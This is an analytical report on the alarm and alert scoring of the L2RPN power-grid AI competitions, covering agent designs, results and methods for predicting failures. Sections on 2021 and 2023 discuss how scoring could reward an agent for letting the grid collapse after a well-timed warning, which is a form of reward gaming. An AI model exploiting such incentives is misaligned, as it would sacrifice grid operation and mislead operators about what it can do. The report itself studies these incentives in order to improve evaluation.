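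Their table of results, however, gives 56 points to alarms raised 45 minutes ahead, which fits a formula that squares the timing error: 100 × (1 − (10/25)²) × 0.67 ≈ 56.

The alarm code that RTE published with Grid2Op also squares the timing error. All nine valid alarms in the results table match the squared version if F for a wrong region is exactly two thirds. One earned the full 100 points for perfect timing and the right region. The other eight compare as follows.

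| Minutes before failure | Alarms | Linear formula, wrong region | Squared formula, wrong region | Score in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 2 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 2 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 2 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The journal version by Marot and colleagues repeats the linear formula and the table without correcting the mismatch. The squared rule penalizes mistimed alarms less than the linear formula does, so an alarm ten minutes from the ideal time loses 16% of its timing points instead of 40%.

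The published code differs slightly from the code that scored the competition. The published version halves the points for a wrong region instead of taking off a third, and its penalty for an unwarned failure is equivalent to −100 points rather than −200. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* confirms the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but it takes the alarm score from separate code. The inference that the competition squared the timing error therefore rests on the table, but it is fairly safe because seven of the nine scores fit only the squared version.

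An alarm raised exactly ten minutes before a failure, at the edge of the window, scores zero for timing. The code then treats it as if the agent had raised no valid alarm and applies the full penalty. An alarm raised five minutes earlier earns at least 24 points under the competition's scoring.

### Sixteen failures

The team xd_silly won with a total score of 57.45, followed by SupremaciaChina with 47.63 and maze-rl with 46.81. This report calls each agent by its team's name. Marot and colleagues analysed the top two agents in detail. Both kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks, and seven of their eight failures were in the same weeks.

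Xd_silly gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. Only one of these nine alarms, the one that scored 100, named the right region and nothing else. An agent that picked one of three regions at random would be right about three times in nine, and would be right at most once about 14% of the time. So the agents may not have been worse than chance at naming the region, but there is no sign that they were better.

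RTE's published code gives no bonus to an alarm that names more than one region, even if one of them is correct, so some of the eight alarms may have named the right region along with one or two others. Such alarms would still have been little help to an operator deciding where to look first.

The table shows that the agents raised an alarm before each of the remaining seven failures. Six alarms came exactly ten minutes before the grid failed and one came 75 minutes before, so all seven fell outside the window and earned −200. The late alarms often followed the loss of a heavily used high-voltage line. The agent probably raised the alarm when the overload appeared, by which time the collapse had already begun, because the simulator disconnects an overloaded line after only ten to fifteen minutes.

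In one February week, both agents raised their alarm at step 20, less than two hours into the scenario. Xd_silly's grid failed at step 22 and SupremaciaChina's at step 23. The operator would have received both warnings at the same time, but xd_silly got −200 points and SupremaciaChina got 24, because its grid lasted five minutes longer. Spread over 24 weeks and weighted by 0.3, this difference is worth 2.8 points in the final score, which is more than SupremaciaChina's 0.82-point lead over third place.

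The table doesn't fully account for the leaderboard either. If the 16 completed weeks count 100 points each, the table implies average alarm scores of 55.4 for xd_silly and 41.1 for SupremaciaChina, but the leaderboard lists 51.94 and 31.17. Marot and colleagues don't explain the gap. The table might come from a later rerun of the same agents, but that is a guess.

### How the two agents decided to raise an alarm

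Van der Sar and colleagues found no paper by any of the winning teams. Information about the agents comes from the organisers' descriptions, the teams' presentations and their code, which RTE's *External Contributions* links to.

Xd_silly uses a neural network to quickly estimate how each possible action would change the spare capacity on the lines. It uses these estimates to search for good sequences of up to four actions, then runs the best candidates through the simulator. It raises an alarm only when it finds no sequence expected to relieve the overload, and must then wait at least three steps before raising another.

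This is a sensible way to connect alarms to what the agent can do, because it has no reason to interrupt anyone about an overload it can fix. But the search covers only four steps, or 20 minutes, and doesn't account for uncertainty about what will happen in that time. It also starts only from an existing overload, so it gives the agent no reason to raise an alarm when the opponent is about to remove a line from a grid without overloads.

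SupremaciaChina is a greedy agent, meaning it considers only the next step. When the grid is in danger, it simulates 208 actions from an earlier competitor's list and picks the best. Its alarms come from a set of rules and a neural network. The rules check whether any line is overloaded, whether any is out of service, and whether at least five steps have passed since the last alarm. The network estimates, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment and allows one if the estimate is above 70%. In validation tests, adding the network to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

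The third-placed agent, maze-rl, used a tree search like the game-playing program AlphaZero's, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. Because the search looks ahead, the team also used it to spot critical situations for the alarms. Maze-rl's alarm score was 29.61, close to SupremaciaChina's 31.17.

The difference in design between the first two agents shows up in how they used the budget.

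| | xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget (maximum 3) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than 1 unit left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average number of actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Most actions in one week | 38 | 64 |

Both agents used only about half of the 1.5 alarms a day that the budget could sustain. SupremaciaChina averaged 0.78 a day but was still unable to raise an alarm for a tenth of the time, because it tended to raise several at once when an overload appeared. A low average therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can raise an alarm when the grid is in trouble.

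In one January week, for example, SupremaciaChina raised an alarm early one evening and had no budget left for another. It then took a long series of actions that moved the grid further and further from its usual layout. Marot and colleagues suspect that it could no longer predict where these actions would lead, since it looked only one step ahead. The grid failed 75 minutes after the alarm. Xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions. Its grid failed 95 minutes before the end of the week, but it had saved enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes before the failure.

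In two other weeks, both agents raised their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the failure, near the ideal time. Marot and colleagues point out that the agents "somehow 'luckily'" ran out of budget at the right time and would probably have raised another alarm if they could have.

The results don't include the number of needless alarms, but the daily averages allow an estimate, assuming they cover all the days played. Xd_silly ran the grid for about 132 days before its failures or the end of each week. At 0.63 alarms a day, it raised roughly 83, or about 17 for each failure that it validly warned of. SupremaciaChina ran the grid for about 136 days and raised roughly 106 alarms, or about 26 per warned failure. Such ratios are expected when failures are rare, and a few of the extra alarms probably belonged to the same incident as a valid one. Others may have concerned a real danger that the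 agent then averted. Still, an operator would have been interrupted about 80 times for five timely warnings of a failure from Xd_silly, and about 100 times for four from SupremaciaChina.

### An agent that does nothing gives the best warnings

Both top agents relied heavily on rules for their alarms. To find out whether rules were the limitation, Marot and colleagues ran their own experiment, separating the part of an agent that acts from the part that raises alarms. They paired each of two acting parts with each of two alarm rules and tested all four combinations on the same 24 scenarios, each a month long.

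One acting part did nothing, and the other was an expert agent that relied heavily on simulation to find remedies. In the first round of tests, neither agent completed a single month, so the organisers had 24 failures from each to check the alarms against.

The simpler rule raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded, and named the region of the overload. With this rule, the agent that did nothing gave a successful warning in 14 of the 24 months, and the expert agent did so in 10.

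The organisers found that the rule had missed failures mainly because the agent had used up its budget on earlier alarms, or because the grid had collapsed too soon after an attack for any alarm to come in time. They therefore added a second condition, based on simulating the loss of each line that the opponent could attack. If a simulated loss pushed some line's loading above a set threshold, and there had been no recent alarm, the new rule raised an alarm for the affected region. This form of N-1 check allows the agent to warn of a danger before any line has failed.

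With the new rule, the agent that did nothing gave a successful warning in 21 months, up from 14, and the expert agent did so in 13, up from 10. The gap between them therefore grew from four months to eight.

Marot and colleagues explain that the rule ignores the expert agent's ability to fix problems. When one line is out of service and another is overloaded, the grid will almost certainly fail if nobody acts, so sounding the alarm in every such case would nearly always be right if the agent did nothing. But the agent solves many of these problems, and the rule's alarms for them use up budget that the agent needs later.

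Even with an unlimited budget, the same alarm rule can also score worse when the agent is better, because a better agent prevents most of the failures that are easy to foresee. In an invented example, a grid faces 100 foreseeable overloads and five attacks too sudden for the agent or an alarm to do anything about. An agent that does nothing might lose the grid in 90 of the overloads and all five attacks. A rule that raises an alarm at every overload would then give warning of 90 of the 95 failures (95%), and 90% of its alarms would be right. A good agent might fix 90 of the overloads and lose the grid only in the other ten and the five attacks. The same rule would then give warning of only ten of the 15 failures (67%), and only 10% of its alarms would be right.

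The remaining failures depend on the agent itself. To warn of them, the alarm has to predict which overloads this particular agent won't be able to fix, which takes more than watching the grid. Xd_silly's method partly does this by searching for a solution first. A designer who improves how the agent acts also has to recheck the alarms, because a rule that worked for an earlier agent may do worse with a more capable one.

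The organisers designed the second rule after studying failures from the first round and then tested it on the same scenarios, so 21 and 13 probably make the rule look somewhat better than it is. The gap may also be wider because the agent that does nothing fails early in the month, with most of its budget unspent, while a better agent lasts longer and has more time to waste its alarms. This difference in timing has little to do with how foreseeable the failures are. Marot and colleagues don't report when the failures happened.

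Even so, the result shows that a success rate for warnings means little without the number of failures. The agent with the best warning record, 21 out of 24, is one that no grid company would want.

### What the alarm score measures

The competition's alarm score combines survival and warning in a way that makes them hard to separate. An agent earns 100 points for every week it survives, with or without alarms. Suppose an agent survives 20 of the 24 weeks and never raises an alarm, losing 200 points for each of its four failures. Its average is (20 × 100 − 4 × 200)/24 = 50, almost the same as the 51.94 of xd_silly, which survived 16 weeks and warned of most of its failures. An operator therefore can't tell from the score alone whether an agent fails less often but without warning, or fails more often but usually warns first.

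Marot and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since avoiding a failure should always be better than predicting one. If an agent scored higher for a well-announced collapse than for surviving the week, it could raise an alarm and then let the grid fail at the ideal moment. They looked for this behaviour in the failures of the two best agents and found none.

Some of the incentive remains, however. In the January week when SupremaciaChina's alarm came too early to count, the agent kept the grid running for 75 minutes after the alarm but had no budget for a second one. If the grid had collapsed 20 minutes sooner, the alarm would have fallen inside the window and the agent would have avoided the penalty of −200, even though a real operator would much rather have had the extra 20 minutes.

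The top five teams finished in the same order on the operating score, the alarm score and the total. The organisers concluded that the competition gave teams enough reason to work on alarms as well as on running the grid, because the best agents did well at both. But survival raises both scores, so the ranking would look much the same even if the teams had differed only in how well they ran the grid. Alarms did affect the margin between first and second place. Those two agents survived the same number of weeks, and about 6.2 of the 9.8 points between them came from the alarm score.

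The paper gives the share of failures with a valid warning, but not the number of alarms in weeks when nothing went wrong. It would be easy to report the two separately.

The competition represents the operator only as an attention budget, a number between 0 and 3. This budget fits into the mathematical framework that reinforcement learning uses, so an agent can learn to manage it like any other limited resource, and the organisers can test every entry under identical conditions. But nobody responds when an agent raises an alarm, and the agent stays in control until the grid fails or the week ends. The results therefore show how often the agents gave between 15 and 45 minutes' notice of a failure, but not how often an operator with that much notice would have prevented it. Most of the alarms would also have sent the operator to the wrong region or to several at once.

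The numbers in the budget are also assumptions. The paper gives no evidence that an operator can handle three alarms in a row but not four, or needs 16 hours to recover from one. A different recovery rate could change which agent looks best. SupremaciaChina lost at least one valid warning because its budget was empty, and it might have done better if the operator were assumed to tolerate more alarms. Finding out how people respond to false alarms would require experiments with real operators.

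The sample is only 24 weeks, and the quality of the warnings can be judged only from the weeks that ended in failure. Five valid warnings out of eight is 63%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. The difference between xd_silly and SupremaciaChina comes from a single failure, and five more minutes in the February week would have changed the count. The opponent's timing also gave both agents much the same bad moments, so their 16 failures provide less information than 16 independent ones would. Only one of the nine valid alarms earned the region bonus, which is worth taking seriously even in a sample this small because a useful agent should have got most of the regions right.

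Marot and colleagues rated the two agents' reliability as good, because the agents ran the grid well and could often raise an alarm before they failed. They judged that the agents mostly failed on credibility, because they were not precise enough about the time or place. They found the agents limited on intimacy, because they took too little account of the operator's attention. They concluded that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough" and suggested that alarms learned from data might do better than rules. When the series included warnings again in 2023, the agents named a particular line whose loss they did not expect to survive, instead of a region.

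## The 2023 competition: alerts about line failures the agent could not survive

In the 2021 competition, an agent had to predict its own failure, even when the failure began with the opponent removing a line at a random moment. Several alarms came too late because the line was already out. In the 2023 competition, an agent instead predicts whether it could keep the grid running for the next hour if a given line dropped out now, which it can try to do while the grid is still intact. At every five-minute step, it raises an alert for each line whose loss it expects it could not handle.

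An agent can raise an alert about a line even when it is almost certain that the grid will get through the evening. Lines rarely fail, but the agent has no remedy if this one does. The alert shows the operator a weak point to work on before anything happens. N-1 security checks serve much the same purpose, but they consider only the grid. An alert also depends on whether the agent could fix the overload that losing the line would cause.

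### The whole test grid, in three zones

RTE and the Île-de-France Region, the regional government for the Paris area, launched the competition in May 2023. Companies and researchers could enter, and the prize was a grant of up to €500,000 for a research project with RTE, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023).

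The agents ran all 118 substations of the test grid, while the 2021 agents had run about a third of them. Artelys, a company that develops decision tools for grid operators, took part and described the set-up in a white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The grid had 186 lines, 62 generators, 99 points of consumption and some storage. Renewable sources made up 30% of the generation, a mix meant to resemble France in 2035. Teams received 832 practice scenarios of one week each, almost 16 years in total.

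Across the whole grid, the agent had about 75,000 possible actions that each rearranged a single substation. The organisers also divided the grid into three zones and let the agent act in each of them independently. If the zones were equal in size, each would offer about 25,000 actions, and choosing one action per zone would give more than 15 trillion combinations. No agent can test them all in five minutes, so every team had to narrow the choice beforehand.

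RTE (2023) published the code that calculates the score for each scenario:

0.6 × operating score + 0.25 × alert score + 0.15 × renewable score.

The renewable score is higher when the agent cuts off less wind and solar power. The code doesn't let the alert score fall below −300 or the renewable score below −100. Very bad alerts can therefore take up to 75 points off a week's total, while wasting renewable power can take off at most 15.

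### Alert when the chance of a blackout exceeds one in seven

Grid2Op includes a reward for training agents to raise alerts. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the following default points after the opponent disconnects a line.

| | No alert for the line | Alert for the line |
|---|---|---|
| The agent survives the next 12 steps | +1 | −1 |
| The grid fails within 12 steps | −10 | +2 |

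The agent also receives 1 point for completing the week, and 0 in all other cases.

Let P be the probability that the grid fails within the hour if the opponent disconnects a certain line. With an alert, the expected reward after an attack is 2P − (1 − P) = 3P − 1. Without one, it is (1 − P) − 10P = 1 − 11P. The alert is the better choice when

3P − 1 > 1 − 11P, which means P > 1/7, or about 14.3%.

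The agent loses 2 points for a needless alert, because it scores −1 instead of +1. It loses 12 for a missing alert, because it scores −10 instead of +2. The reward therefore penalizes silence before a blackout six times as heavily as a needless alert. In the worked example on deferral, a failure was 200 times as bad as an interruption, and the threshold was 1.5%. Under the 2023 values, an agent with a 10% chance of losing the grid after a lightning strike should stay silent, although an operator responsible for N-1 security would probably want to know about that risk.

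The probability of the attack doesn't affect the decision to alert. If the opponent disconnects the line at this step with probability *a*, the alert changes the expected reward by a × (14P − 2), which is positive whenever P exceeds 1/7, however small *a* is. This suits a test of whether an agent can judge its own limits, because the agent doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do. But an operator with ten alerts would also want to know which line is most likely to fail, perhaps because a storm is approaching it.

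Most of the reward depends on how well the agent predicts which attacks it would survive. Suppose an agent loses the grid after 10% of attacks. If it never raises an alert, it averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points per attack. If it raises an alert for every line, it averages −0.7. If it raises alerts only for the attacks it would not survive, it averages 1.1.

The threshold of 1/7 is certain only for the training reward. The official score may use different values, because RTE's scoring code takes the alert score from a separate component, `_AlertTrustScore`, and multiplies it by 100. It would be odd, though, for the organisers to offer a training reward with one trade-off and score agents on another.

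### Alerts for lines that never fail are free

An alert for a line that stays in service does not reduce the agent's reward. RTE's reward code stores the agent's alerts at each step but looks them up only for lines that the opponent has disconnected. If the opponent attacked about once a day, as in 2021, only the alerts for the attacked lines at about seven of the 2,016 steps in a week would affect the reward. The 2021 attention budget allowed at most 13 alarms a week, but the 2023 reward has no such limit.

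An agent that raised alerts for everything would lose a point after each attack it survived. The reward therefore discourages wrong alerts, but not repeated correct ones. If there are ten lines whose failure the agent could not survive for six hours, its best policy is to raise 720 alerts, one for each line at each of 72 steps. That might be acceptable in a control room if the screen kept a list of the ten lines and interrupted the operator only when a new line was added. If the alerts came as 720 separate messages, the operator would soon stop reading them. The competition didn't test either arrangement.

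The alert must be active at the step when the line goes out. If the agent raises it at 17:00 and drops it at 17:05, it gets no credit when the opponent disconnects the line at 17:10. The 2023 reward sets no minimum notice, so an alert that first appears at the step of the attack earns as much as one that has been active for three hours. An operator might therefore receive a valid alert with no time to prepare. The 2021 competition gave no credit for an alarm raised less than ten minutes before the failure.

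It also ignores some collapses. If the grid collapses without an attack in the preceding hour, the alert reward is 0. The reward at the collapse is also 0 if a line stays out for several hours and the agent keeps the grid running for 65 minutes before losing it. By then the agent has earned a point for surviving without an alert, and it keeps that point after the collapse.

### A predicted collapse can pay better than survival

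After an agent raises an alert for a line and the opponent disconnects that line, the agent earns 2 points if the grid fails and loses 1 if it survives. The 2021 organisers had avoided rewarding failure in this way by making survival worth at least as many points as the best-timed alarm.

A collapse also ends the week, so the agent misses any points it could still have earned. Suppose *n* more attacks would follow and the agent would survive them all without needless alerts. Surviving the present attack then leads to −1 + n + 1 = n points, including one for completing the week, while letting the grid fail gives 2. On the alert reward alone, a collapse therefore scores higher if fewer than two attacks remain.

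The operating score discourages this, since it has the largest weight in the total and a blackout is expensive. But a team that trained one network both to run the grid and to raise alerts, with too much emphasis on alerts, could teach it to stop trying to prevent a blackout after raising an alert. It is safer to train the part that raises alerts separately and give it no control over the grid.

### The example agent

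RTE (2023) also published an example agent that finds the weak points by simulation. It first chooses an action for the grid, which by default means reconnecting a line that is out of service. For each connected line that the opponent could attack, it then simulates the chosen action together with the loss of that line, one step ahead, and records the number of overloaded lines and the highest line loading. If the simulated grid collapses immediately, the agent counts every line as overloaded and sets the highest loading to 5.

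The agent ranks possible line failures by the number of overloads and breaks ties by the highest loading. It raises alerts for the failures at the top of the list if their highest loading reaches 0.99. It can raise alerts for at most 30% of the lines, which is six of the 20 it considers.

The example agent checks what the grid would look like five minutes after the loss, but the reward depends on whether the agent could keep the grid running for an hour. It would therefore raise an alert about an overload at five minutes even if splitting a substation could easily fix it. A team can replace the default controller with a better one, but the simulation still includes only the action chosen before the loss, not the response to it. The alarm rules in the organisers' 2021 experiment had the same weakness.

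The simulation can also make the opposite error and miss an overload. If demand is rising, losing a line at five o'clock may not cause one until half past, long after the simulation has stopped.

The 30% limit keeps the number of messages down, but nothing in the reward justifies it. If losing any one of 12 lines out of 20 would give an agent more than a one-in-seven chance of failing, it should name all 12. The example agent would name only six because of the limit.

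### How the Artelys and LJN agents ran the grid

Artelys built its agent from several specialised parts. One part decides whether the grid needs intervention, for example because a present or forecast loading is too high. If it does, a neural network proposes a change to a substation. To train the network, Artelys first used simulations to select a small set of actions that worked reliably, then recorded which of them was best in many situations. The network learned to imitate these choices, and reinforcement learning then refined it to take later consequences into account.

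When switching isn't enough, an optimisation program changes the output of the generators. It tries this with the current layout of the grid, then with the best layouts the network proposed. Another part of the agent returns the grid to its normal layout when conditions are calm. The agent simulates its actions before carrying them out.

Van der Sar and colleagues describe a very similar agent by a team they call LJN. It also learned by imitation and reinforcement and used an optimisation program for the generators. LJN chose its set of switching actions with three separate searches. One looked for the best response to an overload, one for the best response to an attack on a line, and one for actions that would reduce the damage from an attack that had not happened yet.

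Actions of this last kind could reduce the need for alerts. If the agent can rearrange the grid to survive the loss of a line, it no longer has to warn the operator about that line, as it would if it acted only after the loss.

Neither account explains how the agent decides when to raise an alert, so it is hard to tell whether the teams improved on the example agent's method or simply combined it with better control of the grid.

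### Alerts decided first place

Artelys gives these final scores for the top three teams, without naming the other two.

| Team | Total | Operating score | Renewable score | Alert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second team | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third team | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second team did better than Artelys at running the grid and at using renewable power. These two parts gave it 0.6 × 61.93 + 0.15 × 98.10 = 51.87 points, 2.2 more than Artelys' 49.68. But alerts added 15.28 points to Artelys' total and only 12.24 to the second team's, so Artelys finished 0.85 points ahead.

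The second team would have finished first if alerts had counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other two parts kept in the same proportion to each other.

Artelys concludes that its agent was better at foreseeing its own failures. If the official alert score works like the training reward, an agent also earns a point for each attack it survives without raising an alert, so surviving more attacks raises the score. However, the operating score includes the cost of blackouts, and the top two teams were only 0.41 points apart on it. They probably survived about equally often, so most of the 12-point difference in alert scores should come from the alerts themselves. The published scores don't show how many blackouts each agent announced or missed, which would settle the question.

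### Two claims to the win

Artelys says its agent came first on the private leaderboard, which ranked the teams on test scenarios. Its employees Lair, Bossavy and colleagues repeat this in a 2024 conference abstract, *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation*. Van der Sar and colleagues name LJN as the winner and put Artelys second. Neither account comes from the organisers.

The survey by van der Sar and colleagues cites the wrong competition for this result. It refers to the page of a separate L2RPN contest that Delft University of Technology held in the summer of 2023. According to the poster, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023), only students and researchers in the Netherlands could enter. The programme of the award session, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), lists the top three as BYZ-UCSC, ACT SMART and HybridAgent,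 not LJN or Artelys.

Artelys' claim to first place on the leaderboard is the better supported of the two claims, although the table of scores behind it also comes from Artelys. Both claims could still be true, because Artelys doesn't say that it won the grant, and the organisers may have considered more than the leaderboard when they chose a project to fund.

### A later run on 208 weeks

A blog article, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, reports its author's later test on 208 one-week scenarios from the 2023 data. The best version of the author's agent completed 150 (72%) and had an alert score of 44.61. That score is lower than any of the top three in the competition, but the comparison is rough because the scenarios may have been different. Nobody independent appears to have checked the run, and the article doesn't describe how the agent raises alerts.

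The author tested three ways of handling the zones. In the best version, the zones took turns according to priority. An agent that treated the whole grid as one zone did almost as well, with 149 completed weeks and an alert score of 42.94. When each zone acted without regard to the others, the agent completed only 135 weeks, and its alert score fell to 35.07. The agents that completed more weeks also had higher alert scores. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the training reward would lead one to expect this result.

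The best version ran about 70 simulations per step on average, which suggests how much computation a more thorough alert method would need. An agent could check whether it would survive the loss of a line by simulating the loss, choosing a remedy, simulating the next step, and repeating this until it had covered an hour of simulated time. For 20 lines and 12 steps, at 70 simulations each, this would take 16,800 simulations every five minutes, or 56 per second. A trained neural network could estimate the result much faster, but it would need examples of the agent's own failures to learn from.

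Faster simulators would make the thorough method more practical. IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset* describes a competition that reuses the 2023 grid and aims to speed up the simulations by several orders of magnitude. The competition does not cover alerts.

### More evidence than in 2021, but still no operator

The 2023 format provides far more evidence about an agent's judgement because every attack tests it, whether or not the grid fails. At one attack a day, 208 complete weeks would give 1,456 cases, compared with eight failures for each of the two best agents in 2021.

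As in 2021, though, a single score combines survival and warning. Under the training reward, an agent that survives only 70% of attacks averages −0.1 points per attack if it raises an alert before 61% of its blackouts and never raises a needless one. The silent agent that survives 90% of attacks has the same average.

The alerts are also binary. An agent that estimates its chance of failure at 15% sends the same message as one that estimates it at 95%, so the competition can't show whether the agent's estimates are well calibrated.

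The simulation still has no operator to respond to the alerts, and a response could change how an alert is scored. Suppose an agent raises an alert for a line, and the operator starts another generator as a precaution. The line fails an hour later, but the generator keeps the grid running. The agent would lose a point because the reward rule would treat the alert as needless. If a grid company used the same rule to train an agent on its control-room records, the agent would learn to withhold the warnings that had helped most.

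The competition's second track, Sim2Real, tested whether agents could cope with a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. Artelys' score, calculated without alerts, fell from 66.24 to 61.74 on the new simulator and recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. The organisers left alerts out of the scoring on this track, which is unfortunate. If the simulator is inaccurate, an agent that relies on simulated line failures can wrongly predict that it would survive one, and the operator would then see no alert for a line whose loss could cause a blackout.

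## Simulation studies of confidence estimates, approval steps and fallback controllers

The two competitions rewarded agents for predicting their own failures but let the teams choose the method. Other researchers have studied methods for making these predictions, mostly on simulated power grids. Each method uses information the agent already has to estimate whether it will fail, and each misses a different kind of failure.

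### A search that finds no way out

The most direct method is to simulate possible actions several steps ahead and warn the operator if none of them keeps the grid safe. The winner of the 2021 L2RPN competition did this with sequences of up to four actions. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues built a more thorough search into the agent that won the 2022 competition, and describe it in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022).

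From the present state, the program builds a tree in which each branch is a simulated action and each node is the state it leads to. Some nodes are blackouts, and others are recovery nodes, from which the grid runs safely for a set number of steps without further help. The search stops early once it finds enough recovery nodes or reaches the end of the week. The agent then takes the first action on the path that keeps the grid running longest.

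Dorfer and colleagues designed the search tree to choose actions, and the published survival figures measure control rather than warnings. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues report that the agent had a survival rate of 82% on the 118-substation grid when it combined switching with changes in generation, compared with 75% when it only changed generation. If the search ran out of time without finding a recovery node, that would also be a natural reason to warn the operator.

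A warning based on this search could alert the operator unnecessarily, because the search tries only some of the possible actions and can miss a remedy. The search also can't predict the next line failure, so the operator could get no warning before a collapse.

A trained network can replace the simulator to save time. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) replayed 2,860 states from shortly after a line failure about eight times each, changing only the first action. They trained a network on these replays to predict line loadings, further disconnections and the risk of collapse over the next five steps, or 25 minutes. The controller takes the action with the lowest predicted danger, then repeats the comparison from the new state.

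The grid collapsed in 12.2% of the test runs with this controller, in 53.3% when nobody acted, and in 11.1% with a reference controller that used the simulator. These percentages are consistent with a test of 90 runs, in which case the learned predictor lost one more run than the simulator. Even with accurate look-ahead, the available actions didn't prevent collapse in about one run in nine. The collapse rates don't show whether the network had predicted collapse for every option in those runs, or how often it made that prediction wrongly, both of which an operator would want to know.

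### Learning from 40,000 failures

A separate program can also learn to recognise the signs that come before an agent's failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three agents ten times on each of 1,662 one-week scenarios for the 118-substation grid. Of these 49,860 runs, 39,635 ended in failure. The agent that does nothing failed in 99% of its runs, and the two trained agents failed in about 70%.

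The researchers collected observations from 5, 15 and 25 minutes before the failures and mixed them with an equal number of safe ones. They trained five types of model to tell the four groups apart. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, performed best. It distinguished survival from failure in 87% of the test cases and did equally well on separate scenarios from the 2022 competition, which used the same grid.

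The 87% figure reflects both missed failures and false warnings. The model's average probabilities give a rough idea of each. It gave survival an average probability of 90% in safe cases and 38% in cases 25 minutes before a failure. Lehna and colleagues describe the second figure as the model mistaking 38% of those cases for survival, but their chart shows average probabilities, not the share of cases misclassified. If the probabilities are treated as shares of cases, the model warns of about 62% of failures 25 minutes ahead and gives false warnings in about 10% of safe cases.

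The choice of safe cases affects the second figure. They came from heavily loaded moments, which are harder to judge than a quiet night, so the model would probably give false alarms less often over a whole week. A "safe" case could also come from as little as half an hour before a failure, so a warning 35 minutes ahead, the ideal in the 2021 competition, would count as a false alarm.

The model's probabilities would also need correcting before an operator could use them, because half the cases in its training data precede a failure. Suppose it gives a 90% probability of failure, and this is well calibrated on such data. The evidence has then multiplied the odds of failure by nine, from even to 9 to 1. If only one heavily loaded step in 1,000 actually precedes a failure, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

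Most of the useful inputs describe problems that have already started. Among the 30 most important, 16 record how long a particular line has been overloaded. This helps explain why the model does better five minutes before a failure than 25 minutes before. It also has little chance of predicting sudden failures. About 10% of failures followed the loss of one particular line between two substations, after which the grid collapsed within three steps whatever the agent did. An alert of the 2023 kind could identify that line hours earlier.

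The type of agent was also among the 30 most important inputs, which supports the lesson from the 2021 competition that warnings have to be tailored to the agent. Around 60% of the trained agents' failures belonged to a group in which an average of five or six substations had changed from their original settings. An operator who took control 25 minutes before such a failure would have to understand an unusual layout before trying to fix it.

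### Disagreement and unfamiliar states

Another method is to train several neural networks on the same task, each starting from different random values. Their outputs tend to agree where the networks had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses this disagreement to decide when a learned agent should stop controlling a distribution network, the local grid that supplies homes and businesses.

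Each of Zhang's networks predicts a range of possible future rewards for the proposed action. The program combines these ranges into one and calculates how far each network's range lies from the combined one. A large average distance means the networks disagree. The width of the ranges instead measures the ordinary uncertainty of weather, prices and demand.

For example, suppose five networks all predict a cost between 40 and 120 for a windy evening. The evening is risky, but the agent has seen many like it. During an unusual heatwave, the same networks give narrow ranges around 40, 70, 85, 110 and 150. At most one or two of these predictions can be right. An agent that used only one network would be more confident in the heatwave than on the windy evening.

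Disagreement is an indirect test of whether a state is unlike the training data. A more obvious test is to measure the distance to the most similar training state, but Zhang warns that this works badly when each state consists of many numbers, because most distances are then nearly equal. If the numbers were independent and followed a bell curve, the distance between two random states would typically vary by about 52% around its average with two numbers per state, but by only about 4% with 324, as in one of the simple grid agents described earlier. Real grid readings rise and fall together, so the problem is less severe, but an unusual state can still be hard to identify by distance alone.

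Both tests detect unfamiliar conditions, so they can give false alarms and miss familiar dangers. A public holiday with unusual but light demand would trigger a needless warning, while a winter peak that the agent has seen a hundred times, and handled badly on ten of them, might trigger none. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer. Zhang mentions slow changes, such as corroding connectors and ageing cables, that are hard to tell from random noise, and false readings that an attacker has made to look normal.

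### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction takes any score the agent produces and uses past cases to work out how large an error to expect. In an invented example, the agent predicts the highest line loading half an hour ahead. Its designer takes 999 past cases that were not used in training and records how far the true loading exceeded the prediction in each. The 950th smallest of these errors is 0.04. The chance that the true loading in a new case exceeds the prediction by more than 0.04 is then at most 5%. If the agent predicts 0.97, the upper bound is 1.01, so the agent warns the operator.

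With *n* held-out cases and a permitted error rate α, the designer ranks the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the agent works. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to plan for regional power outages.

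The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. This condition easily fails on a grid, because held-out data from summer is a poor guide to January, and retraining the agent changes which states it encounters. The guarantee also applies only on average. A 5% error rate allows about 100 wrong bounds in a week of 2,016 steps, and all of them could fall in the evening peaks.

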